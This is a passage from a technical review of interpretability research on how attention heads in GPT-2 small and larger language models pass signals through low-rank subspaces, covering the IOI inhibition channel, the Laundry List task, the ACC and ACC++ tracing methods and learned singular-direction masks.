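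The switch in attention carries over to the output at least partly. When Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel between minimally different IOI prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5%, somewhat less than with the gradient-trained direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). This leaves the two names almost tied on average, so it makes sense that the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

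### Position and name

Wang and colleagues had already found, by patching whole heads, that position matters more than the name in the inhibition heads' output. The scaling experiment locates much of that position signal along identifiable lines in the residual stream. The result may also explain why keeping one term per head preserves less than half of the score, since the name signal probably needs other terms. Wang and colleagues' prompts drew on 100 first names, and a single number per head is a poor way to encode which one to avoid. However, the name accounts for only 0.99 of a total of 3.30, or 30%, in their fitted linear formula, which seems too little to explain the whole loss. Some of the position signal may also lie outside the chosen terms.

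Wang and colleagues also traced where the position signal comes from. They patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Changing the names while keeping their positions produced less than 8% of that drop. So the earlier heads supply the position, and the name must reach the inhibition heads another way. They may read it directly from the second "John", which gets about half of their attention.

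The meaning of "position" is less settled. Lengthening the text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 instead of 3.56, so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to consist mostly of the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues describe it as a choice between name one and name two. In IOI sentences, the first name is also farther from the repeat, so switching the order of the names changes the distance too. The scaling experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a causal model of the task in which position is either first or second and the name is a separate variable.

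### The Laundry List task

With only two names, an index and a yes-or-no signal look the same. Longer lists make it possible to tell them apart, and two findings suggested that the channel operates on such lists. In web text, the inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the text should avoid repetition. At a comma, for instance, they often attend to items already mentioned. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* had found that, in the larger GPT-2 medium, part of the IOI circuit belongs to a more general procedure for copying from a list of options.

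Merullo and colleagues therefore created the Laundry List task. Each prompt names objects to buy, then lists all but one in a shuffled order, and the model has to supply the missing one. If the shopping list is a plate, a pear and a pen, and the second sentence mentions the pen and the plate, the answer is "pear". Because of the shuffling and the change in sentence format, the model can't rely only on induction heads to continue an earlier pattern. There are 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

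GPT-2 small does poorly on this task. It is right 64% of the time with three objects and about half the time with four, and its accuracy keeps falling as the list grows. It also has a strong bias towards the last object, whether or not that is the missing one. The inhibition heads are highly active where the model has to answer, and they attend to the objects that have already appeared twice.

Changing a single term, as in the IOI experiment, could not direct head 9.9 to every object. It mostly moved attention to the first or last object and did little to separate the ones between them. The formula above suggests why. With one direction, each object has a single number kⱼ. A large positive α favours the object with the highest number, and a large negative α favours the one with the lowest. An object whose number falls in between can get the most attention only if something else in its attention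 score favours it.

Merullo and colleagues then varied the terms 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 together, leaving out head 7.3, whose term had mattered least. (The text of *Talking Heads* gives the third term as 8.6.10, almost certainly a misprint, because 8.10 is the remaining inhibition head and the scaling experiment used 8.6.10 as a control.) They set each signal to every multiple of 10 from −100 to 100, giving 21³, or 9,261, combinations, and ran all the prompts of a given list length at each one. For every combination, they recorded which position in the list received most of head 9.9's attention on average.

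The result is a map of a three-dimensional space, divided into regions by list position. The first and last objects each have a region, and each object added between them takes up a new wedge. The attention formula predicts roughly this pattern, because each object now has three numbers instead of one, and the object whose numbers best match the direction of the three signals receives the most attention. In principle, three dimensions can hold many such wedges, but they become thinner as the list grows. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges in GPT-2 small were narrow and had begun to fragment.

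### What limits recall

To test whether the map affected the answers, Merullo and colleagues set the three signals to the correct object's region. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The gains were smaller for longer lists.

The gain from this intervention is evidence that the model's answers respond to a position signal in these three dimensions, and that the signal the model produces by itself is often wrong or too weak. The intervention is not a usable repair, because it requires knowing the position of the correct answer in advance.

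Merullo and colleagues attribute the failures on long lists to the model's poor use of the space and to the space running out of room. In their results, the first cause seems to matter on much shorter lists than the second. Accuracy already drops between three and four objects, where the map is still orderly, and supplying the right position recovers much of the loss at three. The map breaks into fragments only at nine or ten objects.

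With eight objects, the model still failed about half the time when it received a signal for the right position. A third likely cause is that the map records where head 9.9 attends on average over many prompts, so the same setting may select the wrong object on some of them. Other heads also contribute to the answer, and the grid of values may not have included the best settings, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. The main evidence for a capacity limit is that the regions and the accuracy get worse together as lists grow, but list length could affect accuracy in other ways.

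Larger models also became less accurate as the lists grew, though more slowly. This happened in GPT-2 XL, OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and Pythia-6.9B, which did well up to about ten objects. The tests measured only accuracy, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether larger models have a higher-capacity version of the same channel or solve the task in a different way.

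## Tracing the channels an attention head uses on one prompt

Merullo and colleagues chose the inhibition terms by hand, using scores that depend only on the weights. But a head can have different functions in different texts, and such scores can't show which of its rank-1 terms it uses in a particular text. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella instead run the model once on a single prompt and take a head that attends strongly to some token. They work out which terms of the head's QK matrix produced that attention, and which earlier components wrote the signals that those terms read. Repeating this for the earlier heads gives a circuit for that prompt. Franco, Crovella and their colleagues have published three versions of the method, which differ mainly in the criterion for whether a signal matters.

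### Splitting one attention score

For a given pair of tokens, each rank-1 term of a QK matrix adds one number to the attention score:

score(i, j) = Σ sₖ·(uₖ·xᵢ)·(vₖ·xⱼ)

In GPT-2 small, the sum has 64 terms. Scores here are taken before the division by 8. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, observed that a few terms are usually large and positive, while the others have mixed signs and roughly cancel. They discard as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and keep the rest.

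Suppose a head had only six terms, worth 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to a score of 14. The four smallest terms add up to −1, and including the 6 would raise that sum above zero, to 5, so the rule drops those four and keeps 9 and 6. The kept terms add up to 15, slightly more than the true score. They can never add up to less than the true score, because the dropped terms always add up to zero or less.

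The rule can drop large terms. If the terms were 10, 8 and −8, it would keep only the 10, although removing the 8 would lower the score from 10 to 2. Franco and Crovella acknowledge this weakness. Their rule ignores strongly negative terms, which they found help to determine when a head does not attend to a token.

On 256 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just 2 or 3. The counts were also small on 256 short excerpts of ordinary text. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than it looks, because the rule would keep few terms even if the contributions were random. For example, 64 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 typically have a sum about 8 away from zero. When the sum is positive, the five or so largest numbers are enough to reach it, so the rule would discard the rest.

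The same terms also recur across prompts, which is more telling. Inhibition head 8.6 used the same set of about six terms on prompt after prompt. Mover head 9.9 used more, and 12 of its terms each appeared at least 100 times. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one term for where it attends, although Merullo and colleagues found no dominant term in what it writes for an induction head. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, which makes sense because it has to check whether two tokens are identical. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, a few entirely different terms dominated their scores.

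The directions also seem to carry recognisable content. Franco and Crovella projected every token's vector onto the 12 key-side directions of head 9.9. The projections were clearly longer for names than for other words, as expected for a head that attends to a name and copies it.

### From one score to a circuit

The next step is to find out who wrote the signals. Let o be the output that an earlier head adds to the query token. Franco and Crovella weight the edge from that head by

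weight = Σ √sₖ·(uₖ·o)

where the sum covers only the kept terms. For an output that the head adds to the key token, vₖ takes the place of uₖ. The square root divides each singular value evenly between the two tokens. Reversing both vectors of a term changes nothing in the score, so they choose the signs that make uₖ·xᵢ positive. A positive weight then means that the earlier head pushed the token further in the direction that raised the score.

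Layer normalisation comes between the earlier head's output and the later head's input. Some of its steps merge into the weight matrices. The remaining step divides the token's vector by a scale, and Franco and Crovella divide each earlier output by the same scale. The contributions then add up correctly for that prompt, but the edge weight ignores the slight change in scale that removing one of them would cause.

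Most earlier heads write at least a little into the kept directions, so Franco and Crovella select only the smallest group of heads whose weights add up to at least 70% of the total. If five heads contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two are enough. The procedure then repeats from each selected head that "fires", meaning that it gives more than half of its attention to a single token. It skips cases where that token is the first in the prompt, because heads tend to attend there when there is no useful information to move.

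Filtering the terms made the known inhibition heads easier to identify. With all 64 terms, many heads appeared to feed mover heads 9.9 and 10.0, and the inhibition heads did not stand out. With only the kept terms, head 8.6 stood out for both mover heads, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also became visible for 9.9.

Franco and Crovella started traces at the three mover heads on 256 IOI prompts and combined them into one graph. A stricter version, with only the edges that occurred more than 170 times, has 21 heads. Such a trace can reach only 16 of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching, because the others, such as the backup heads, don't feed the mover heads. The stricter graph contains 11 of those 16, which gives a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.52 (11 of 21). Both figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy because they count the three mover heads, which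 are presumably in the graph as the traces' starting points. Without them, recall would be 0.62 (8 of 13) and precision 0.44 (8 of 18).

A head outside the known circuit isn't necessarily an error, since patching can miss heads too. The fuller graph includes head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave" in the usual example) and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. It also shows that heads in the first layers write information to the correct name's token that the mover heads later use to attend to it. Wang and colleagues had not traced this part of the process.

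### Testing an edge in one place or everywhere

An edge weight estimates an effect but doesn't test it. Franco and Crovella therefore removed signals and measured what happened. The signal on an edge is P·o, where P projects onto the kept directions, and there are two places to subtract it:

| Intervention | Where the signal is removed | What can respond directly |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Input of the receiving head | Only that head |
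| Global | Output of the sending head | Every later component that reads those directions |

A local intervention removes one subspace edge, while a global one removes a signal that several edges may share. Franco and Crovella also ran each test in reverse by adding a second copy of the signal.

Removing a signal lowered the logit difference for almost all the edges tested, and doubling it raised the logit difference. Edges with larger weights generally had larger effects. The edits were small. After a local intervention, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999, and the length typically changed by less than 1%. For comparison, the researchers edited the same number of directions chosen at random from the dropped terms. These random edits were probably smaller, though, because the kept terms make the largest contributions.

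The exceptions show that lowering a head's attention score doesn't always make the model's answers worse. Removing signals locally from the input of mover head 9.6 at the last token lowered its attention score, as expected, but the model's answers improved. Other heads may have compensated, or head 9.6 may have been doing something unhelpful on those prompts.

Franco and Crovella removed all the outgoing signals of heads 0.9 and 0.11. This had a large effect when done globally, and a smaller one when done locally at the receiving heads in the graph. The global effect was larger for both heads together than for either one. They take the difference between the global and local effects as a sign that the model has other paths for the same task. Some of those paths may be receivers that read the same signals but are missing from the graph.

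### Measuring attention against the other tokens

The 2024 method has a more basic problem. It explains a score, but a head's behaviour depends on its attention weights, and these depend only on differences between scores. Softmax turns the scores into

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

If a term adds 9 to the score of every token, the factor exp(9) appears in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so it cancels. In the example with six terms, the 9 could be the largest part of the score and still not affect where the head attends. A key bias in GPT-2 adds the same amount to the score of every token the head could attend to, yet the 2024 method includes it in the decomposition.

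*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) replaced the score with a better target. Their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem. Given a head that attends to a token, the task is to find the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written into that subspace. The method is called attention-causal communication (ACC).

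Its central quantity is relative attention:

relative attention(i, j) = score(i, j) − average score of the other tokens

A constant that all tokens share cancels out of the measure. The measure is also linear, so like the raw score, it splits into contributions from rank-1 terms, and each of these splits into contributions from earlier components.

The link to softmax is an inequality: for any set of numbers, the average of their exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of their average. So if a token's score is no higher than the average of the others, its exponential is no higher than the average of theirs, and it gets at most an even share of the attention, which is 1/n when n tokens are available. Any token that gets more than an even share must therefore have positive relative attention, so removing enough signals to bring its relative attention down to zero is certain to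 remove the head's preference for it. The claim of a "provable causal relationship" between the signals and attention is based on this.

ACC chooses the subspace by taking the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the whole relative attention. This is the same as dropping the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, so it is the 2024 rule applied to a different quantity. ACC then chooses the smallest set of earlier components in the same way.

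The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, whose scores after the division by 8 are 2, 4 and −6. The first token's relative attention is its score minus the average of the other two, 2 − (−1) = 3, but it gets only about 12% of the attention because the second token scores much higher. ACC can therefore keep collecting signals after the head has stopped attending to the token. In later work, Franco and colleagues concluded that the linear measure had added spurious components to the traces.

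The guarantee also covers only the arithmetic inside one head, for that head's input with the normalisation factor fixed. It doesn't establish that the model's answer depends on the head. The method needs no counterfactual prompts, but it still compares the actual run with one in which the signal is zero. If a component writes the same amount in some direction on every text, that constant counts as part of the signal. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for a related reason.

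Using ACC, Franco and Crovella consistently found small subspaces, and intervening on the signals in them changed the model's performance. The resulting circuits matched published ones about as well as circuits from other discovery methods did. They also found control signals that direct heads to an "attention sink", a token (such as the first) that receives attention when a head has little to contribute. On IOI in GPT-2, these signals are in the token being attended to, while in the newer Gemma-2 2B they are in the token the head attends from. So some signals between components only keep heads idle and don't carry information about the text.

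### ACC++ and the softmax

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ACC as ACC++ in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. ACC chose directions and components separately, so a component that mattered in one direction could also be counted in others. ACC++ instead treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components (the embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLP layers), each paired with 64 directions, for a total of 7,552 candidates.

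Each candidate has a list of numbers, one per token, for how much it adds to that token's score. Adding up all the lists gives the head's exact scores. ACC++ then ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, a general technique that scales an input up gradually from zero and adds up the effect of each part along the way. Let cⱼ be what a candidate adds to the score of token j, and let pⱼ(t) be the attention that token j gets when every score is multiplied by t. The candidate's credit for the head's attention to token s is

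credit = ∫₀¹ pₛ(t)·(cₛ − Σⱼ pⱼ(t)·cⱼ) dt

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to token s with the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens. A candidate that adds the same amount to every token gets no credit, because the attention weights sum to one and so the bracket is zero.

At t = 0 all tokens get equal attention, and the bracket equals the candidate's relative attention apart from a constant factor. As t rises, the tokens competing most strongly for attention count for more. Suppose a candidate adds 5 to the scores of both "Mary" and "John" and nothing to other words. Relative attention gives it a lot of credit for the attention to "Mary", because it raises the score of "Mary" relative to most of the sentence. If the two names already take nearly all the attention, integrated gradients give the candidate much less credit, because it does little to favor one name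 over the other.

ACC++ removes candidates one at a time from the top of this ranking and recomputes the true attention weight after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below k/n, where n is the number of tokens available and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 16 tokens and k = 2.5, this threshold is about 0.16. The removed candidates become the edges of the trace. ACC++ doesn't update the ranking during the removal, so the set is small but not necessarily the smallest possible.

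ACC++ runs the search once for the query side and once for the key side. On the query side, it removes a candidate from the token that the head attends from. On the key side, it removes what the component wrote in that direction from all the available tokens at once, because they all compete for attention. A full trace starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer and works backwards.

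Franco and colleagues chose the threshold k by plotting attention weights, multiplied by n, for each model and dataset. The plots bend between 1.5 and 2.5, where attention changes from nearly even to unusually concentrated. They used 2.5 for the English IOI experiments and 1.5 for the multilingual ones. Lower values produce larger graphs. They list the lack of a principled threshold among the method's limitations.

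### Biases and rotary embeddings

The decomposition assumes that an attention score is just one token's vector times the QK matrix times another's. But GPT-2 adds a bias b to each query, making it Q·x + b. In rotary models, the query is R·Q·x, where R is the rotation for the token's position. These models also add a bias to keys or rotate them in the same way.

The earlier versions dealt with biases by giving every token's vector an extra coordinate that is always 1. For rotary models, ACC used a different QK matrix depending on the positions of the tokens. ACC++ puts both adjustments into the token's vector instead. Let Q⁺ be the pseudoinverse of Q, for which Q·Q⁺ is the identity. Then

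Q·x + b = Q·(x + Q⁺·b)

R·Q·x = Q·(Q⁺·R·Q·x)

The right-hand side of both lines is Q times an altered token vector. Rewriting the keys the same way gives each head a single QK matrix, which needs only one SVD. This works only if Q and K have full rank and are well-conditioned, which Franco and colleagues confirmed for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

In a rotary model, the singular directions are the same at every position, but they apply to the rotated vector. The direction the head reads in the residual stream therefore changes with the token's position, so a channel isn't quite a fixed subspace of the stream.

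### Smaller graphs and readable signals

The changes made the traces much smaller. Franco and colleagues compared ACC and ACC++ on IOI and two other short tasks. One is to predict a pronoun of the right gender, and the other is to complete a span of years with a later year. The average sizes per prompt were:

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
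| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

The reduction in edges ranges from half for Pythia on the years task to more than 99% for Gemma on the pronoun task. Some of it may come from ACC++'s more lenient stopping point. ACC removes signals until relative attention reaches zero, which brings attention down to an even share or less, while ACC++ can stop when attention is still two and a half times an even share.

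ACC's IOI graph for GPT-2 small has more nodes than the model has components, so it must include some components more than once, presumably at different tokens. Its edge count therefore can't be compared directly with that of a component circuit.

The ACC++ circuits were smaller than the ACC circuits but overlapped with published reference circuits about as well. Most of the signals used only one singular direction. On IOI, removing or boosting the signals changed the model's performance substantially, while doing the same with random signals had much weaker effects.

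Signals this narrow are easier to describe in words. Franco and colleagues automated the descriptions for all the signals from 100 IOI prompts, about 13,000 in GPT-2 small, 15,000 in Pythia and 22,000 in Gemma. A query-side signal raises attention only when the key side carries a matching signal, so they first paired each query-side signal with the key direction that gives the highest score. (For a single rank-1 term, that is the term's other vector.) They then searched a collection of ordinary text for pairs of tokens that activate both directions strongly, and a language model wrote a short description of what those pairs have in common. In a second prompt, they asked a model to judge whether the description fitted particular examples, some of which were strong activations and some random text.

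They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the strong activations than for the random text, after correcting for the large number of tests. By this criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively. Earlier work reported 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained specifically to find such directions.

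Franco and colleagues point out that a signal can pass this test with a description that is only slightly better than nothing. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random features, so the percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for random directions in the same heads. The drop from GPT-2 to Gemma also suggests that results from the smallest models may not carry over to larger ones.

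### Different prompts, different signals

Because every prompt has its own trace, Franco and colleagues could ask whether a model solves the same task the same way each time. They represented each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their singular directions. They defined the distance between two circuits as the fraction of their combined edges that appear in only one of them, then grouped similar circuits together.

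The IOI prompts used 15 templates with different wording, and the right name came either first, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", or second. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, and wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups by wording. Averaging the circuits over all the prompts would hide both patterns.

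In GPT-2, many signals were the same whether the correct name came first or second, but head 9.9 received very different ones at the last token. In one traced prompt, the correct name came second: "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads wrote a signal to "Kelly" whose automatic description was "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the matching signal to the final "to", so head 9.9 attended from there to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, the descriptions were vaguer and mentioned tokens that complete a sequence or repeat an earlier element. Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head can do its job with different upstream mechanisms.

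A sign reversal may explain part of the difference between the two name orders. Merullo and colleagues had found that reversing an inhibition head's signal along one direction switches which name head 9.9 avoids. Franco and colleagues found that the signals at head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity between the two name orders, as a single direction with a reversed sign would produce. Automatic descriptions of the two signs could easily sound like two different mechanisms. But a sign reversal can't explain all of the difference, because the grouping compared which edges and directions appeared in each circuit, and those differed too.

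Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The languages shared many components, as earlier work had found. The signals were partly shared and partly specific to a language. Circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more than the other pairs did.

The distances between circuits also correlated with standard measures of how different the languages are. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 for differences in syntax and 0.88 for differences in ancestry, and the values for Gemma-2 2B were similar. But four languages make only six pairs, and three of the four are closely related, so most of the correlation could come from English being far from the rest. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

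The multilingual result helps motivate subspace edges even without the correlation. Two languages that use the same heads look alike in a component circuit, and their difference is visible only when the edges specify which direction carries the signal.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

All three versions of the method decompose the QK matrix, so they explain why a head attended to a token but not what it copied from it. For example, Merullo and colleagues found a link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the value input of inhibition head 7.9. A QK trace can include head 3.0 if its output also makes 7.9 attend more to the second "John", but the edge will then go into 7.9's key input. If head 3.0 only affects what 7.9 copies, the trace will omit it, even though the copied signal steers the mover heads.

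Tracing also stops at MLP layers. The 2024 method left them out. ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the layer to write that signal, even if the layer was only transforming something an earlier head had written.

Attribution graphs from Anthropic (2025) trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. At first, the graphs broke down the computations of MLP layers but not of attention. Anthropic then added a way to decompose attention scores, using pairs of learned features instead of singular vectors.

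Cho and colleagues, in their paper of September 2026, propose to describe both halves of a head with singular vectors. They write the head's two matrices as

QK = Σ λᵢ·qᵢkᵢᵀ  and  OV = Σ ωⱼ·oⱼvⱼᵀ

Suppose a token with vector x attends to a token with vector y. The pair qᵢ and kᵢ works as a gate. It adds λᵢ·(qᵢ·x)·(kᵢ·y) to the attention score, so it raises the score only if both tokens match their side of the pair. The vector vⱼ then determines how much the head can move. With full attention on y, the head writes ωⱼ·(vⱼ·y) along oⱼ, and the total length of what it writes is

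√(Σ ωⱼ²·(vⱼ·y)²)

Information passes from the source token to the other token when a gate is open and the source token has a component along a vⱼ with a large enough singular value.

Their clearest example is head 25 in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B. Automatic descriptions link its second query direction to festivals such as Christmas and its second key direction to months, holidays and seasonal events. Two of its value directions respond to Christmas and to Halloween with pumpkin spice. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", which is consistent with it adding the Halloween sense to "pumpkin". This attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the singular value of the second QK term to zero. Other singular vectors of the same head respond to phrases such as "from" followed by a place, so the label "Halloween head" would miss part of what it does.

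They also use the gates to explain why words with specific meanings tend to pass information to vaguer ones, as "Newton" does to "he". They measured how much information a word carries by how far it shifts the model's answers to 150 questions from the average over 800 words. More informative words had larger projections onto the heads' leading key and value directions, so they tend to be both easier for a head to attend to and stronger sources once it does.

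The word "channel" is looser here than in the traces. Softmax combines all the QK terms into one attention weight, and that weight multiplies the whole OV matrix. An open gate therefore lets through everything the head would copy from the token, not only the content paired with that gate. The example head's query, key and value directions may match because training aligned them, but the formula doesn't require it. The formula also leaves out the rotary embeddings that Llama models use, so it doesn't give the exact score for tokens at different positions.

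Cho and colleagues base their descriptions and projections on the three largest terms of each matrix. In GPT-2 small, that choice would have missed the inhibition term 7.9.6. Their account also covers only a single head, so it describes what passes from one token to another but doesn't identify the earlier component that wrote the signal or the later one that reads the result. ACC++ already identifies the earlier component for the query and key inputs. Projecting earlier outputs onto the vⱼ directions as well would be a natural way to extend a trace to the value input.

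## Learning which singular directions a task needs

A trace explains where one head attends on one prompt. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) instead look for the rank-1 terms that GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They give each term an adjustable weight, called a mask, and train all the masks together. The masks cover the OV matrices and the MLP layers as well as the QK matrices, so they also apply to what a head copies.

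### How the masks work

Ahmad and colleagues append a 1 to every input vector so that the SVD includes the biases, as Franco and Crovella did in the earlier versions of their method. They decompose the QK and OV matrices of each head and both matrices of each MLP layer, the first of which maps the residual stream to 3,072 neurons and the second maps back. A QK matrix then has 64 rank-1 terms, and an OV matrix has 65 because the output bias can point outside the 64 dimensions the head otherwise writes in. The two MLP matrices have up to 769 and 768 terms, which brings the total for the whole model to 37,020.

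With a mask mₖ between 0 and 1, a term whose normal reading is vₖ·x writes

sₖ·[mₖ·(vₖ·x) + (1 − mₖ)·(vₖ·x̃)]·uₖ

Here x̃ is the component's input on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different right answer. A mask of 1 leaves the term unchanged, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the value computed from x̃. Later layers therefore still receive the kind of input they normally receive.

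If all of a head's OV masks are 0 or 1, its output is P·o + (I − P)·õ, where P projects onto the write directions with a mask of 1. This is the formula for a subspace edge, except that every later component receives the same mixture. An MLP layer mixes twice, before and after the nonlinear step, so no single term runs from the residual stream through the layer and back.

The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimise

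loss = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ·Σ mₖ

The second part is an L1 penalty, which pushes every mask towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.00015, so a term is worth keeping only if raising its mask from 0 to 1 lowers the KL divergence by more than 0.00015.

### Why QK matrices need a different rule

In a QK matrix, a masked term simply shrinks towards zero:

score(i, j) = Σ mₖ·sₖ·(uₖ·xᵢ)·(vₖ·xⱼ)

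Ahmad and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the corrupted part. First, it would add a second set of similarities to the same softmax, and the two sets would interfere. Second, a corrupted prompt has almost the same wording as the original, so its attention scores may be almost the same too. The corrupted part could then substitute for the clean one, and the penalty would drive the mask to zero even for a term that the task needs.

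The second reason applies to the other matrices as well. If an OV term has the same reading on both prompts, masking it doesn't change the output, however much the model relies on it. In the pronoun task, for example, the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The largest OV term of head 11.7 writes in a direction that raises the logits of "her" and "herself". Its singular value is 22.07, more than twice that of any other gender or number term that Ahmad and colleagues list, but its mask ended at 0.000013. Its average reading was 0.755 on prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 on prompts that call for "she", so the corrupted prompt supplies nearly the same value. Outside the QK matrices, the masks therefore pick out the terms that distinguish the two prompts, which may be far fewer than the terms the model uses.

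### Results on three tasks

Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks for IOI, for the pronoun task and for Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. On held-out prompts the results were:

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
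| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not reported | not reported |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same top prediction. The full model's accuracy on IOI is well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured, probably because they compared only the logits of the two names, while here the correct name must have a higher logit than every other token.

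A direction counts as removed if its mask ends at 0.01 or lower. The percentages are high, but the model has so many directions that about 3,200 remain for IOI, 1,800 for Greater-Than and 1,200 for the pronoun task. Ahmad and colleagues also report 98.7% for IOI, which is higher because it counts directions with a singular value near zero as removed. The masks also stay fractional, because the procedure doesn't round them to 0 or 1 at the end, as Bhaskar and colleagues do with their edge weights. Many of the remaining directions may therefore carry a blend of clean and corrupted readings.

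Ahmad and colleagues write that the model can lose over 95% of its directions on Greater-Than and the pronoun task "with minimal impact on performance". That is fair for the pronoun task, where accuracy fell by two points. On Greater-Than, the masked model made a different top prediction on two prompts out of three. Some of those predictions may still be right, since any later year is a valid answer, and a small change can alter the top prediction when many years have similar probabilities. Without the share of valid answers before and after masking, however, the claim has little support on this task. The KL divergence is also hard to interpret because there is no figure for a fully corrupted model to compare it with. On IOI, accuracy fell by nine points and nearly a quarter of the predictions changed.

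One control for a learned mask is to keep the same number of directions but choose them in a simpler way. Ahmad and colleagues report that their masks gave a substantially lower KL divergence than either the largest singular values or randomly chosen directions. The appendix they cite for details gives no numbers for either comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Merullo and colleagues' experiment with the inhibition heads at least supports the claim about the largest singular values, since keeping only the largest term in each head removed nearly all of the inhibition.

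The IOI masks also broadly match the known circuit. Mover heads, backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer have higher average QK masks than other heads. Ahmad and colleagues compare averages here, and don't report how many heads outside the circuit also keep strong directions.

### What the directions in head 9.6 do

Head 9.6 is one of the mover heads in the IOI circuit. Ahmad and colleagues examined three of its QK terms and measured how much each added to the attention score of different tokens:

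| Term (numbered from 1) | Mask | Raises attention to | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | First token of the prompt | Detecting the start of the text |
| 7 | 0.64 | Names, rather than verbs | Separating people from actions |
| 28 | 0.97 | Names, especially at first mention | Marking important entities |

Term 7 gives the clearest separation. On average, it added 3.52 to the scores of names and other entities and subtracted 4.44 from the scores of action words such as "went" and "gave". Term 28 is harder to label because it doesn't respond only to entities. In the published examples, it added between 4.05 and 5.68 for names at their first mention and 2.07 for "Kevin" at its second mention, but it also added 2.92 to 3.85 for "and".

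On every prompt, term 1 gives the first token a score 20 to 25 times higher than any later token. Similar terms appear in other heads and tasks, and they resemble the attention-sink signals that Franco and Crovella found. The rule for QK matrices probably explains why term 1 kept a mask of 0.53. If a corrupted reading had replaced it, the term would have behaved the same way, and the penalty would have removed it.

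In mover head 9.9, term 16 scores a repeated name 2.31 lower on average than its first mention. This would steer the head away from the second "John", but wouldn't help the head choose between "Mary" and the first "John". The evidence for term 20 of head 10.0 is much weaker because the term favours the indirect object in 54 to 59% of cases, which is not far above chance if the choice is between two names.

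These labels describe what the terms respond to. The masks show that the kept terms together preserve much of the model's behaviour, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't remove term 7 or term 28 alone to see what failed. Their Greater-Than results show that a term can respond to the relevant token and still be masked out. In head 9.1, term 26 gave its highest score to the last two digits of the starting year, the token that matters for this task, on 90.9% of prompts. Its mask still ended near zero, perhaps because other terms in the head do the same job.

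### Switching the pronoun

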